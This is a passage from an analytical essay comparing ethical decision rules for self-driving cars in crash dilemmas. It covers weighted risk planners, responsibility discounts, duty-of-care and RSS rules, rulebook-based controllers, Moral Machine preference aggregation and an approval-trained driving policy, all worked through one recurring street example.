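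Finally, a "moral profile" determines how the car weighs its occupants' claims against everyone else's. Under risk-averse altruism, the car protects the highest-ranked road user as long as the risk to its own occupants is not severe. Under threshold egoism, it protects its occupants as long as the risk to someone of higher rank is not severe. A severe risk is roughly a 10 per cent chance of serious injury, which Evans and colleagues place at a change in speed of 6.94 metres per second for a pedestrian and 7.78 for people in a head-on vehicle crash. The whole procedure applies only in a dilemma, when every available manoeuvre would endanger an occupant or someone else, or break a traffic rule.

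In their worked example, a car carrying a child and two adults must hit a young pedestrian, another car or a wall. At 15 metres per second, hitting the wall or the other car would seriously injure the occupants, so the altruistic car switches to protecting them and hits the pedestrian, who has the highest rank of anyone present. The egoistic car hits the wall, because the pedestrian and the people in the other car outrank its occupants and would suffer severe injuries. At 7.5 metres per second, the altruistic car hits the wall and the egoistic one hits the pedestrian. This is an awkward result, because someone who chose the altruistic setting would get a car that spares pedestrians at low speed but hits them at high speed, when they are most likely to die.

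Something similar happens in the street example if the pedestrian ranks first and the occupant last. Under the altruistic profile, the car avoids the barrier, where the occupant's harm would be 0.20, and swerves left to spare the pedestrian. Under the egoistic profile, it steers into the barrier, because that is the only manoeuvre that threatens nobody of higher rank. The altruistic choice is also fragile, because the occupant's harm on the left would be 0.10, exactly at the limit, and a slightly higher estimate would send the car into the pedestrian instead.

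Evans and colleagues concede that switching completely from one person's safety to another's may look extreme, and that designers could find compromises. The example suggests they should, because the altruistic profile chooses the left swerve by considering only the pedestrian's expected harm and the occupant's limit. The danger to the motorcyclist has no effect on the decision. Refusing to add claims together is a reasonable answer to the bruises, but it doesn't require ignoring everyone except the person ranked first.

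### The Munich planner, step by step

By contrast, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp took every consideration into account at once. Their planner applies the same procedure to all driving, including dilemmas.

The planner begins with a reference path to the destination and generates many variations on it, each combining a sideways shift with a change in speed. Smooth curves turn these combinations into trajectories two seconds long. For every trajectory, the planner estimates the risk to each road user, using the collision forecasts and the harm regression described earlier.

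In that regression, an impact on the driver's side looked worse than the same impact on the passenger's side, because the driver's seat was occupied more often in the American crash records. A planner using those coefficients would have been biased toward hitting other cars on the passenger's side, so Geisslinger and colleagues made the two sides symmetrical.

Next, the planner sorts the trajectories into four validity levels. Some are physically impossible, some would collide if everything went as planned, some exceed the maximum acceptable risk, and the rest are valid. The planner considers only the best level that contains any trajectories, so it always has something to choose from, even when no option stays within the maximum acceptable risk.

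It then scores the trajectories at that level. The score combines risk, comfort and progress towards the destination if the trajectories are valid, but only counts risk if none is valid. The car follows the lowest-scoring trajectory for a tenth of a second, and then the process starts again.

The moral content is in the risk part of the score:

$$J_{\text{Risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - \frac{w_B}{N} J_R$$

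The first term, J_B, is the average risk, which the previous section called the Bayes principle. J_E is the inequality measure above. The maximin and responsibility terms are

$$J_M = \left(\max_i H_i\right)^{\gamma}, \qquad J_R = \sum_i r_i R_i$$

where Hᵢ is the harm to person i, γ is an exponent of at least 1, and rᵢ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that records how far person i is responsible for the danger. The three weights w set how much average risk, inequality and worst harm count.

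In the preprint of the 2023 paper, the formula's last term is misprinted as a second w_B J_B, which would cancel the first and remove total risk from the formula. The surrounding text makes clear that the responsibility term belongs there, and Geisslinger's dissertation gives the formula in the form above. Without the division by N in the last term, any responsibility above one third in a scene with three people would make a person's risk count in a manoeuvre's favour, as far as the total-risk term is concerned.

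For the equality term, the planner compares the risks from individual collisions rather than each road user's total risk. It considers the car's possible collisions with everyone nearby, but for each other road user it considers only the collision with the car. If it added up the car's risks before comparing them, the car would nearly always appear to be the worst-off party, and the equality term would start protecting it.

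All this takes little computing time once the estimates exist. In Geisslinger's tests on a laptop, the moral formula accounted for about 0.1 per cent of the extra computing time. Collision probabilities took 37 per cent, the harm model 25 per cent, and checks against fixed obstacles such as road boundaries 24 per cent.

### How the weights decide

The 2023 paper argues that the weights should come from a social consensus, so it does not set them. Its simulations used equal weights for illustration. The street example shows that much depends on which weights are chosen.

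Set w_B and w_E to 1 and γ to 1, and leave out responsibility. Without the maximin term, the left swerve scores 0.080, the barrier 0.120 and braking 0.152, so the car goes left. The maximin term then adds 0.8 times its weight to the left swerve, but only 0.2 times its weight to the barrier. The left swerve stays ahead as long as

$$0.080 + 0.8\,w_M < 0.120 + 0.2\,w_M$$

which means w_M must be below about 0.067. Above that, the car hits the barrier. A designer who gave the worst-off a tenth of the weight of the other two considerations might think of it as a minor adjustment, and it would decide the outcome.

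This happens because the terms are on different scales. Worst harm can be close to 1 in any fast collision, but the other terms multiply harm by a probability. In ordinary driving those probabilities are tiny, so the imbalance is far greater than in the example. The exponent γ is meant to correct this by shrinking the worst-harm term, since raising a number below 1 to a power above 1 makes it smaller. With γ at 10, the tipping point in the street example rises from 0.067 to about 0.37. Geisslinger and colleagues describe γ as a discount factor for the missing probabilities, but in practice it is another moral weight.

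Geisslinger later ran an online survey to find values for the weights. Each of its nine questions showed two people and two options, with a collision probability and a harm for each person, and asked which option was fairer. Each answer rules out every set of weights that would have favoured the other option, so nine answers narrow the possibilities considerably. After removing people who clicked through too fast, Geisslinger had 247 respondents. Their average weights were 53.5 per cent for total risk, 34.7 per cent for maximin and 11.7 per cent for equality.

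With these weights and γ at 1, the barrier scores 0.100 in the street example, braking 0.213 and the left swerve 0.301. The car would swerve left only if γ exceeded 17. The survey's cost differences are all multiples of 0.1, which suggests that the questions were designed with γ at 1. A planner with a larger γ would apply people's answers to a quantity they had not judged.

About 80 per cent of the respondents were men, most were German, and few were over 40, so the averages do not represent the public. Geisslinger acknowledges this and also raises a general problem with averages. Respondents disagreed sharply when asked to weigh total risk against worst harm, so an average of their views is a compromise that few of them may have chosen. Finding a consensus would require asking which settings people would accept.

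### Discounting the risk of people who caused the danger

The pedestrian in the street example stepped out against the signal, and none of the calculations so far has taken that into account. A responsibility discount does, by counting a person's risk for less because that person created the danger. If the pedestrian's discount is r, the plain sum of risks becomes

$$\text{brake: } 0.156 - 0.150\,r \qquad \text{left: } 0.100 - 0.010\,r \qquad \text{right: } 0.120$$

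Braking and swerving left both score 0.096 at r = 0.4. With any larger discount, the car brakes in a straight line, which spares the motorcyclist but leaves a 30 per cent chance of hitting the pedestrian.

To decide who is responsible, the Munich planner works out each road user's reachable set, the area they could physically and lawfully reach by a given moment. If a possible collision lies inside the set, the person was entitled to be there, and the planner applies no discount for rule-breaking. If it lies outside the set but the person could still physically get there, the planner treats that person as responsible. Reachable sets also help assign responsibility in cases such as a rear-end crash, where the driver behind had the means to avoid it. The planner also assigns every motorised road user a small amount of responsibility based on mass, regardless of behaviour, because heavy vehicles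 create most of the danger on the road.

Geisslinger and colleagues argue that this discount is fair and discourages abuse. If pedestrians know that an autonomous car will always stop, some may walk out in front of it on purpose, and the discount gives them a reason not to. It also addresses the complaint about careful riders and reckless drivers, which a sum of injuries could not represent.

The difficulty is knowing what someone is responsible for. Geisslinger and colleagues cite the philosopher Antti Kauppinen's point that a careless pedestrian differs from one who runs into the road to escape an attacker, although both break the same rule. A child chasing a ball breaks it too. Geisslinger and colleagues also give a harder case for the software, in which another vehicle swerves to avoid something that the car's sensors cannot detect. The planner may assign that driver responsibility for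 a sensible reaction. Values for r also still have to be set, and in the street example, whether the car drives at a person depends on whether r is 0.3 or 0.5.

Keeping r below 1 prevents the worst abuses of the idea. If a person's risk counted for nothing, the total-risk term would not protect them, and if it counted negatively, the term would favour harming them. Geisslinger describes this limit as the line between taking responsibility into account and punishing people, and the formula stays within it. But a pedestrian who loses 40 per cent of that protection for a traffic offence might not see the difference.

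### Whether the principles belong together

The planner has drawn two kinds of criticism. Tolksdorf and colleagues object to its estimates, saying that it considers risk only from the car's perspective and so misses how danger differs between the parties. They are partly right, because the planner leaves out other people's uncertainty about the car. But the harm regression does predict a worse injury for the lighter and less protected party, and the planner keeps each party's risk separate.

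In *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) object to the principles themselves. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, Kirchmair and Paulo argue that Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp took some of the principles out of context, and that these principles directly oppose each other in certain situations.

These principles conflict in the street example. Maximin over harm favours the barrier, while total risk and equality both favour swerving left. Responsibility can also conflict with equality. In the plain sum, a discount of more than 0.4 made the car brake. If the equality term is added at the same weight as average risk, no permissible discount can make the car brake, because the equality term still counts the pedestrian's risk in full. A designer could set r to 0.9 and believe that jaywalkers' responsibility now affected the car's choice,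 when the choice in this example had not changed.

Geisslinger's dissertation contains material for a reply. Each principle goes wrong when used alone, so the planner uses the others to restrain it. A planner that followed only equality, for example, could choose certain disaster for two people over a slight risk for one. An expert group advising the European Commission had also recommended shared principles over a single one. For 80.6 per cent of the survey's respondents, some set of weights reproduced all nine of their answers, compared with about 7 per cent for answers given at random. Geisslinger adds that engineers aim to improve on what exists, and offers the planner as a first suggestion, not a finished ethical theory.

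This is a convincing answer to the charge of conflict. When people care about several things, those things sometimes conflict, and a planner that could never represent such a conflict would leave something out. The survey result also offers some support, though it shows only that people's judgments fit such a mixture, not that the mixture is right.

The objection that maximin has been taken out of context is harder to answer. Rawls proposed it for choosing a society's basic institutions, and had people ignore probabilities because they had none to rely on behind the veil of ignorance. A car has estimates of the probabilities, but maximin does not use them. Rawls's argument, if accepted, also supports letting maximin decide alone, and gives no reason to weight it at 35 per cent. As one term in a weighted sum, maximin loses the support of Rawls's theory, just as minimising total risk loses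 the support of utilitarianism. The weighted sum therefore needs its own justification, and so far the main candidate is that people tend to agree with it when asked.

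## Following duties and the rules of the road

Every rule so far lets the car lower one person's risk by raising another's, provided the total risk, its spread or the worst case improves. A duty-based rule forbids some of these trades. The car has duties to each person on the road, such as keeping a safe gap and yielding the right of way, and it may not break a duty to one person in order to help another. Philosophers call this approach deontological, meaning that an act is right or wrong depending on whether it fulfils or breaks duties, and good results do not excuse a breach.

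Chris Gerdes, an engineer at Stanford, and collaborators at Ford developed the most detailed version of this approach for cars. According to Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, the project began with Ford's policy of always following the law. The team wanted to know whether that policy applied to automated driving and when, if ever, a car could ethically break a traffic law.

### The duty of care

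In *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022) treat driving as a social contract. Its terms are the traffic code, the court decisions that interpret it, and the general legal duty to take reasonable care. American traffic law does not require a driver to work out which crash would be best for society, so they conclude that an autonomous vehicle need not do so either.

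The first principle is that the car keeps a strict duty of care to every road user and never breaches its duty to one to resolve a conflict with another. It may break an explicit traffic rule only when a collision is imminent, no lawful manoeuvre would avoid it, obeying the rule would lead to greater harm, and breaking it would not reduce anyone else's safety margin. Where the law leaves room for judgement, with words such as "practicable", the car may choose manoeuvres that keep traffic moving without unreasonable risk.

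The exception for emergencies follows the legal defence of necessity. In a case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, a California judge wrote that nobody should have to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". The defence normally requires a court to weigh the harm avoided against the harm done. D'Amato and colleagues simplify this by counting any collision as harm, whatever its severity, so the planner does not need a scale for ranking injuries.

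To apply the principles, the planner draws three boundaries around the car. The outermost marks where other people's movements might force an uncomfortable ride. The next is the duty-of-care envelope, the smallest distance to another road user that counts as reasonable, given the speeds, the road surface and what that person can be expected to do. The innermost marks a collision, with a small margin for sensor error. When the planner predicts that someone will cross it, it works through its options in a fixed order:

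1. Avoid the collision while obeying traffic law and keeping the duty-of-care distance from everyone.
2. Give up that distance to the person in danger of being hit, but to nobody else.
3. Break a traffic rule as well, if the car can return to lawful driving or a safe state afterwards.
4. Brake and steer as hard as possible to soften the collision, still keeping the distance from everyone else.

In one case, a pedestrian steps into a two-lane road divided by a double yellow line. If the opposite lane is empty, the car crosses the line and goes around the pedestrian. If another vehicle is coming, the car stays in its lane and brakes, even though it will hit the pedestrian.

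The street example has the same structure. Swerving left has the lowest total risk, but the duty of care rules it out because it would endanger a motorcyclist who is riding lawfully and has no part in the conflict. Ruling out the barrier is less obvious, since no duty is owed to a barrier. But D'Amato and colleagues say that the car will not intentionally create a second collision to resolve the first, which leaves braking in a straight line. The car would still brake in a straight line if the pedestrian's risk were twice as high.

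A stronger duty to the pedestrian could mean choosing the barrier instead. The Uniform Vehicle Code, the model for state traffic laws in the US, requires drivers to take due care to avoid hitting pedestrians, regardless of its other provisions. Goodall (2014), in *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act*, asks whether a car should expose its passengers to a small risk to protect others from an equal or greater one. If this is a question of rescue, the passengers can reasonably refuse, but here the car's own movement threatens the pedestrian. The occupant can reply that swerving right raises their risk from 0.006 to 0.120 because somebody else ignored a signal. Both claims are serious, and the principle of honouring duties doesn't rank them.

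The approach often leaves the danger with whoever created it, but the rule does not require fault. D'Amato and colleagues allow that the car's own failure may have caused the conflict. A pedestrian who crosses on a green signal, and whom the car notices too late, is treated the same as one who crosses on red. The rule keeps other people out of a crash, which is easier to defend in the motorcyclist's case than in the blameless pedestrian's.

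### How much space the car owes

A planner cannot apply a duty to keep a reasonable distance until that distance is specified in metres. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) provides formulas for calculating it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) set out RSS, which comes from the driver-assistance and self-driving company Mobileye, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*.

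"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" argues for a proof of safety because test driving cannot supply one. The paper estimates that human driving causes about one fatal accident per million hours, and that people would expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that on the road would take some thirty billion miles, and a change to the planning software would mean starting again. The paper's model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), aims to guarantee that a car never causes a crash. No proof can guarantee that the car will never be in one, since a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop them from hitting it.

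It starts from five common-sense rules. Don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, take care where you can't see well, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another. The first becomes a minimum gap:

$$d_{\min} = \left[\, v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}} \right]_+$$

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes a bad case in which the front car brakes at b_max while the rear car accelerates at a throughout its response time and then brakes at b_min. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero.

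Suppose one car follows another, both at 20 metres per second, with illustrative values of 0.5 seconds for ρ, 3 m/s² for a, 4 m/s² for b_min and 8 m/s² for b_max. The rear car covers about 10 metres before it starts braking and 58 metres while it brakes. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the safe gap is about 43 metres. Raising b_min, the rear car's guaranteed braking, to 6 m/s² reduces the gap to 24 metres. If the front car could instead stop instantly, the original gap would grow to 68 metres.

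When the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car must brake at b_min or harder, after its response time, until the gap is safe again. A proof by induction shows that a car that always responds correctly never runs into the car in front, because each dangerous episode begins from a safe gap and the required response ends it without a collision. Similar formulas govern sideways movement. Two vehicles side by side are already too close lengthwise, so the car in the street example may not move towards the motorcyclist. RSS also requires a car to dodge someone who breaks the rules, but only if it can do so while respecting its duties to everyone else.

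The guarantee depends on assumed values such as b_max, and the proof no longer applies if the front car brakes harder than that. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set such values. But larger margins are not always safer. D'Amato and colleagues point out that the RSS gap is well above what the law requires, and that an overly cautious envelope can rule out evasive manoeuvres that would have worked. For example, a car required to stay very far from oncoming vehicles may hit a pedestrian it could have steered around.

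### From duties to code

Many planners use model-predictive control, which repeatedly works out the best steering and braking for the next few seconds. Németh, of Hungary's Institute for Computer Science and Control, puts rule-based principles into the controller's constraints and consequences into its cost function, so the car does as much good as it can within its duties. In the street example, the car would still hit the barrier if the constraint protected only the motorcyclist. To make the car brake, designers need to add another duty, such as the ban on a second collision.

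Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) built a controller of this type around a priority order in *Ethical Decision-Making Platform in Autonomous Vehicles With Lexicographic Optimization Based Model Predictive Controller*. "Lexicographic" is the technical term for such an order when it is strict. If r₁, r₂ and so on measure how badly a manoeuvre a violates each rule, the general method is

$$r_1^{*} = \min_a r_1(a), \qquad r_2^{*} = \min_a r_2(a)\ \text{ subject to }\ r_1(a) = r_1^{*}, \qquad \ldots$$

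The software finds the smallest possible violation of the top rule, keeps the violation at that level, and then minimizes the violation of the next rule. In *Lexicographic Mixed-Integer Motion Planning with STL Constraints*, Halder, Christ and Althoff combine a rulebook with reachable sets, which their planner uses to prevent collisions with other road users.

Solving several problems in sequence takes time that a moving vehicle may not have. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a controller that solves a single problem with four tiers: safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency. The controller, a research prototype from the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, squares each violation and multiplies it by a weight that is far larger for the higher tiers. It replans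 ten times a second, with a median solving time of 28 milliseconds, and records which rules it relaxed and by how much, so that an engineer can reconstruct why it broke a rule.

This only approximates a strict order, as Hajieghrary and colleagues acknowledge. The controller squares violations before weighting them, so very small ones add almost nothing to the penalty, even in the top tier. If the weights are 10,000 for safety and 100 for regulation, a safety violation of 0.01 adds 1 to the penalty and a regulatory violation of 0.2 adds 4, so the controller accepts the first to avoid the second. In 150 simulated scenarios based on Waymo recordings, the controller matched human drivers on average across sixteen safety and regulatory rules. But its compliance with the speed limit and with staying on drivable surfaces was about two percentage points lower, mainly in the hardest scenarios.

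Someone also has to assign the tiers. Torc's prototype puts collision avoidance at the top and the time gap to the vehicle ahead at the bottom, below comfort, whereas RSS makes keeping that gap the first duty.

### Rulebooks that leave some questions open

The rulebooks that Censi and colleagues developed at nuTonomy don't have to rank every rule against every other. One outcome counts as at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. If a rulebook doesn't rank two rules against each other, it may leave some outcomes unranked too.

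Suppose a stationary vehicle blocks part of the lane. A car can stay in the lane and pass very close to it, or cross the line and leave plenty of room. If the rulebook ranks neither clearance nor lane-keeping above the other, it permits both paths. A regulator could leave that choice to each manufacturer, but the developers must complete the ranking before the planner can choose a path. Different settings may also need different rankings, so *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for testing cars against rulebooks, offers its own ranking only as a baseline.

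One of nuTonomy's tests shows how the ranking of rules can change what a car does. The planner receives false data showing that two vehicles have appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, while the car is travelling at 9.5 metres per second and cannot stop in time. If all collisions count equally, the car swerves into the opposite lane, because the longer path gives it more room to slow down. If avoiding collisions for which it would be at fault takes priority over avoiding those that others cause, the car stays in its lane and crashes at a higher speed. That priority might reflect a real duty to the person in the other lane, or merely the manufacturer's interest in avoiding liability, and the code would look the same in both cases.

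Another difficulty is the number of rules needed. When Censi and colleagues wrote, nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules. They estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would require about 200, including one against scaring farm animals.

### When a tiny gain outranks everything else

Strict priority works badly with probabilities. Lower-ranked rules matter only when options tie on the higher-ranked ones, and estimated risks almost never tie exactly. For example, a car might face an expected harm of 0.000010 if it waits behind a parked van and 0.000011 if it passes. If safety ranks above progress, the car waits as long as that difference remains, even if the van is there all day.

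Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, offers a remedy. Each rule gets a risk measure ρ and a threshold γ, and only the excess counts as a violation:

$$r_{\text{risk}}(\tau) = \max\{\rho(r_\tau) - \gamma,\ 0\}$$

Here τ is the car's trajectory and r_τ is the uncertain degree to which it will break the rule. With a threshold of 0.0001, waiting and passing both score zero on safety, so the choice depends on progress. Designers can choose a different risk measure for each rule. A comfort rule might use the average outcome, while a collision rule might use the average of the worst tenth of outcomes, because a plain average would hide a severe crash. The method also accounts for how people react to the car, such as when slowing down near a crossing makes a pedestrian more likely to step out.

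The threshold solves the problem of the parked van, but it makes the choice abrupt when risks fall just on either side of it. A trajectory with a risk of 0.000101 still loses to one with a risk of 0.000099, however much worse the second is on every lower rule. Allowing some trade-offs between rules near the threshold would make the choice less abrupt, but it would also give up part of the strict order.

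### When obeying the law is the more dangerous choice

Traffic law is more flexible than an old objection to law-abiding cars assumes. Goodall repeats Patrick Lin's example of a car that meets a fallen branch on an empty road and waits for someone to clear it, because going round would mean crossing a double yellow line. But D'Amato and colleagues cite a Texas appeal court, which held that leaving a lane is no offence when it is prudent in order to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed.

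Goodall worries more generally that computers interpret rules literally. A car with an absolute duty not to harm people might not brake before a crash, because braking would give its passengers whiplash. Envelopes and graded violations help because they specify what the software should do when it cannot follow a rule perfectly, but they still depend on someone having foreseen the situation.

Motorway speed is a harder case. Wongpiromsarn describes a road with a limit of 65 mph on which most people drive at 80, where either obeying the limit or keeping up with the traffic could make a crash more likely. D'Amato and colleagues argue that the car should obey the limit, because the necessity defence covers imminent danger, not a slightly higher chance of a crash over many miles. They accept that strict compliance may reduce mobility somewhat, and say that developers who think a rule is bad should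 take it up with regulators. They also argue that changes to the traffic code can improve safety only if cars follow it. This is a good reason for manufacturers not to choose which laws to obey, but if driving at 65 does cause more crashes, people will be hurt while regulators decide whether to change the limit.

### Braking as the default

Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, reaches much the same answer for emergencies, but for different reasons. Hölzer, a doctoral researcher in Hamburg who also works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, argues that cars should brake by default in a crash scenario until they can manage the uncertainties of swerving. A swerve is justified only if the car can estimate the extra risk and show that it is acceptable. But people in the next lane may react unpredictably, and the sensors may have missed someone. Leaving the road adds loose surfaces,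 hidden obstacles and the chance of rolling over.

Hölzer also appeals to a United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping, which permits evasion on three conditions. The manoeuvre must be at least as safe for the occupants and other road users as braking, it must not cause a collision with another road user in the car's path, and it must not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard. Swerving left in the street example conflicts with the second condition. Whether swerving right into the barrier meets the first depends on how one reads it. The swerve carries less total risk than braking, but it fails if each person must be at least as safe, because the occupant is far worse off.

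Third, most such dilemmas would begin with somebody breaking the law. Hölzer finds it ethically questionable to resolve them by weighing the lives of law-abiding people against the lives of those who caused the danger. This objection supports a duty to the motorcyclist but has little bearing on the barrier.

The argument from uncertainty is strong for present-day cars, but it is provisional because it depends on the limits of what a car can detect and predict. Experiments on staying in lane can test whether braking is as predictable as Hölzer supposes. The argument gives no reason to prefer braking to the barrier in the street example, where the estimates are assumed to be correct. By contrast, a duty not to draw in the motorcyclist would still apply even if the car had perfect sensors.

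### The price of refusing to trade

The hardest cases for duties are those where a small breach would prevent a great harm. Suppose three pedestrians step out instead of one, each facing the same risks as before. Braking now has a total risk of 0.456 and swerving left 0.120, yet the duty to the motorcyclist still forbids the swerve. The envelope makes this duty stricter by also barring the car from coming too close to uninvolved people. Taken literally, the principles could require a car to run over a child rather than squeeze past an oncoming vehicle with slightly less than the proper margin.

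D'Amato and colleagues have a partial reply. The duty-of-care envelope is supposed to be the smallest reasonable distance, and it accounts for what others can be expected to do. If an oncoming driver has time to slow down, the car may be able to go round the child without breaching any duty. A well-chosen envelope would therefore remove many of the worst cases, including some that a larger margin like RSS's would create.

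It would not remove them all, and D'Amato and colleagues concede that their principles don't guarantee the best outcome. But people outside a conflict can rely on the car not to involve them in it, and the car's software doesn't calculate whether one person is worth more than another. Germany's ethics commission likewise opposed sacrificing people who had no part in creating the danger.

Some philosophers would let a duty give way once enough is at stake. A designer could add such an exception, perhaps allowing the car to swerve when doing so cuts total risk by more than 0.3. The car would then swerve for the three pedestrians but only brake for one. But the motorcyclist's protection would depend on a threshold that someone has to choose, and on injury estimates that the duty-based approach otherwise doesn't need.

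## Learning the rule from people

Caps, weights and duties all require someone to choose numbers, such as how far to discount a jaywalker's risk or how much harm a car must prevent before it may endanger a bystander. One proposal is to base those numbers on the public's views, because the public will bear the risks and philosophers have not agreed on a theory that would make asking people unnecessary. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues also argue in *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018) that a rule every ethicist accepted would still be useless if citizens disliked it enough to stay out of the cars.

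### Forty million choices

The Moral Machine is a website that opened in June 2016 and was eventually available in ten languages. It presents crash dilemmas as a game. In each dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. One picture shows who will die if the car stays on course, the other shows who will die if it swerves, and the user clicks on the outcome they prefer. A session has 13 dilemmas, which together vary nine factors: species, number, age, gender, fitness, social status, whether pedestrians are crossing legally, whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car has to swerve. Awad and colleagues collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

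Each dilemma changes several factors at once, so the researchers estimated each factor's separate effect on the chance of being spared. That chance was 0.49 higher for the younger group than for the older one, so users spared the younger group in roughly three choices out of four. Users also strongly preferred sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer. They had a moderate preference for sparing people who crossed legally, and only weak preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course.

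The strength of these preferences varied between countries. A statistical analysis grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters. Respondents in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, had a much weaker preference for the young. Those in the Southern cluster, which consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence, had a stronger preference for the young, for women and for the physically fit. The Western cluster included North America and much of Europe.

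Respondents in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were also less tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. The size of the responsibility discount determines whether the car in the street example endangers the pedestrian or the motorcyclist, so if a manufacturer set the discount from local opinion, the same car could behave in opposite ways in two countries.

The sample was self-selected, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers against treating it as the final word. A bigger problem for anyone writing a cost function is that every character in the game lives or dies with certainty, so users never had to compare a 30 per cent chance of a moderate injury with a 10 per cent chance of a severe one. Geisslinger's survey for the Munich planner was far smaller, but its questions included probabilities, so its answers are much easier to use.

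### One model per voter

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, turned the Moral Machine data into a procedure that a car could run. They had about 18 million choices from 1.3 million people. They described each outcome x by 23 numbers, including a count for each type of character, and gave each voter a matching list of weights, β. The voter's score for an outcome is the weighted sum βᵀx plus some random noise, and the probability of choosing outcome x over outcome z is

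$$P(x \succ z) = \Phi\big(\beta^{\top}(x - z)\big)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which equals 0.5 when the two scores are the same and approaches 1 as x's score rises above the other. For each voter, the software finds the β that makes their answers most probable, then averages all 1.3 million lists of weights into one. The car picks the outcome that scores highest under the average weights, but only if it has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law does not settle it.

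Noothigattu and colleagues proved that when a single model of this type represents the voters, the outcome with the highest score wins under nearly every standard voting rule. These rules include the Borda count, which awards points by rank and which some philosophers also use to make decisions when they are uncertain which moral theory is right. In 3,000 test cases, the averaged model chose the same winner as a Borda count over the voters' separate models 98.2 per cent of the time with two options, and 95.1 per cent with ten.

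Those figures show that the average closely matches the individual models, but the models themselves may not describe the voters accurately, because the typical voter answered about 14 questions, too few to pin down 23 weights. In tests with simulated voters, the method found the right winner 84.3 per cent of the time when each voter gave 30 answers, and 92.4 per cent when each gave 100. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge the shortage of answers and cite later work that improves predictions by assuming that voters' weights have a common distribution.

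Better data would not fix what averaging does to minorities. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, study a population of two groups, each of one mind. If each group's weights are an arrow, θ is the angle between the arrows and α is the minority's share of the population, then the average arrow lies at an angle φ from the majority's, where

$$\tan\varphi = \frac{\alpha\sin\theta}{(1-\alpha) + \alpha\cos\theta}$$

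The minority gets its way in a fraction φ/θ of the disputed cases, and this fraction shrinks as its values move further from the majority's. A minority of 30 per cent wins about 26 per cent of the disputes if the groups disagree about half of all cases (θ = 90°), but only about 13 per cent if they disagree about five cases in six (θ = 150°).

People could also exaggerate their answers to pull the average towards their own views. Feffer and colleagues show that there may then be no stable outcome, and that in any stable outcome where each group settles on a single answer, the majority wins every dispute. Picking one voter at random and using that person's model would remove the incentive to lie and give each group a proportionate share of influence, but a pedestrian's survival would then depend on which voter was picked.

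### Training a car on approval

Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, do without a vote and train a driving policy directly on people's approval. Their software takes over when braking can't prevent a collision, and it can stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. During training, raters compare two responses and pick the more ethical one. A reward model R learns to score responses so that the scores predict these choices, using the Bradley-Terry formula:

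$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

Equal scores predict an even split. A lead of one point predicts that raters will prefer A 73 per cent of the time, and a lead of three points, 95 per cent. The policy then learns by trial and error to earn as much as possible of a mixed reward:

$$R_{\text{total}} = 0.3\,R_{\text{base}} + 0.7\,R_{\text{learned}}$$

The base term covers fixed safety constraints, and the learned term is the reward model's score, so the raters' taste dominates.

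Mbrice and colleagues wrote 200 scenarios and kept 40 for testing. For each scenario, a codebook specified the "utilitarian" answer, the action with the fewest pedestrian casualties. The policy trained on human feedback gave that answer in 17 of the 40 tests (42.5 per cent). When the team removed the feedback and trained on the environment's reward alone, accuracy peaked at 90.3 per cent. They conclude that their raters preferred inaction or self-sacrifice to redirecting harm onto someone else, and that the policy learned this preference from them.

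In the street example, such a reward would favour braking in a straight line, which is the closest option to staying on course, or hitting the barrier, which puts the danger on the car's own occupant. It would count against swerving towards the motorcyclist, even though that has the lowest total risk. The published results don't show whether braking or hitting the barrier would score higher.

The explanation doesn't fit the results very well, though. The policy trained on feedback sometimes swerved right but never left, although left was the correct answer in half of the 200 scenarios. Swerving left every time would have scored about 50 per cent. A dislike of redirecting harm ought to count against both directions, unless the scenarios put self-sacrifice mostly on the right. Self-sacrifice is also an odd reason for missing the codebook's answer, because the codebook counts only pedestrian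 casualties, so a car that hits a wall to spare pedestrians should match it. The paper is also inconsistent about the cause. In the caption to one graph, it attributes the behaviour to the reward model overfitting to noise in the raters' preferences, but in the discussion it denies that the behaviour was a failure of the model.

The two headline figures may not be comparable either. A test on 40 scenarios cannot produce a score of 90.3 per cent, because 36 correct answers make 90.0 and 37 make 92.5. The 90.3 figure appears to be a high point from the training run.

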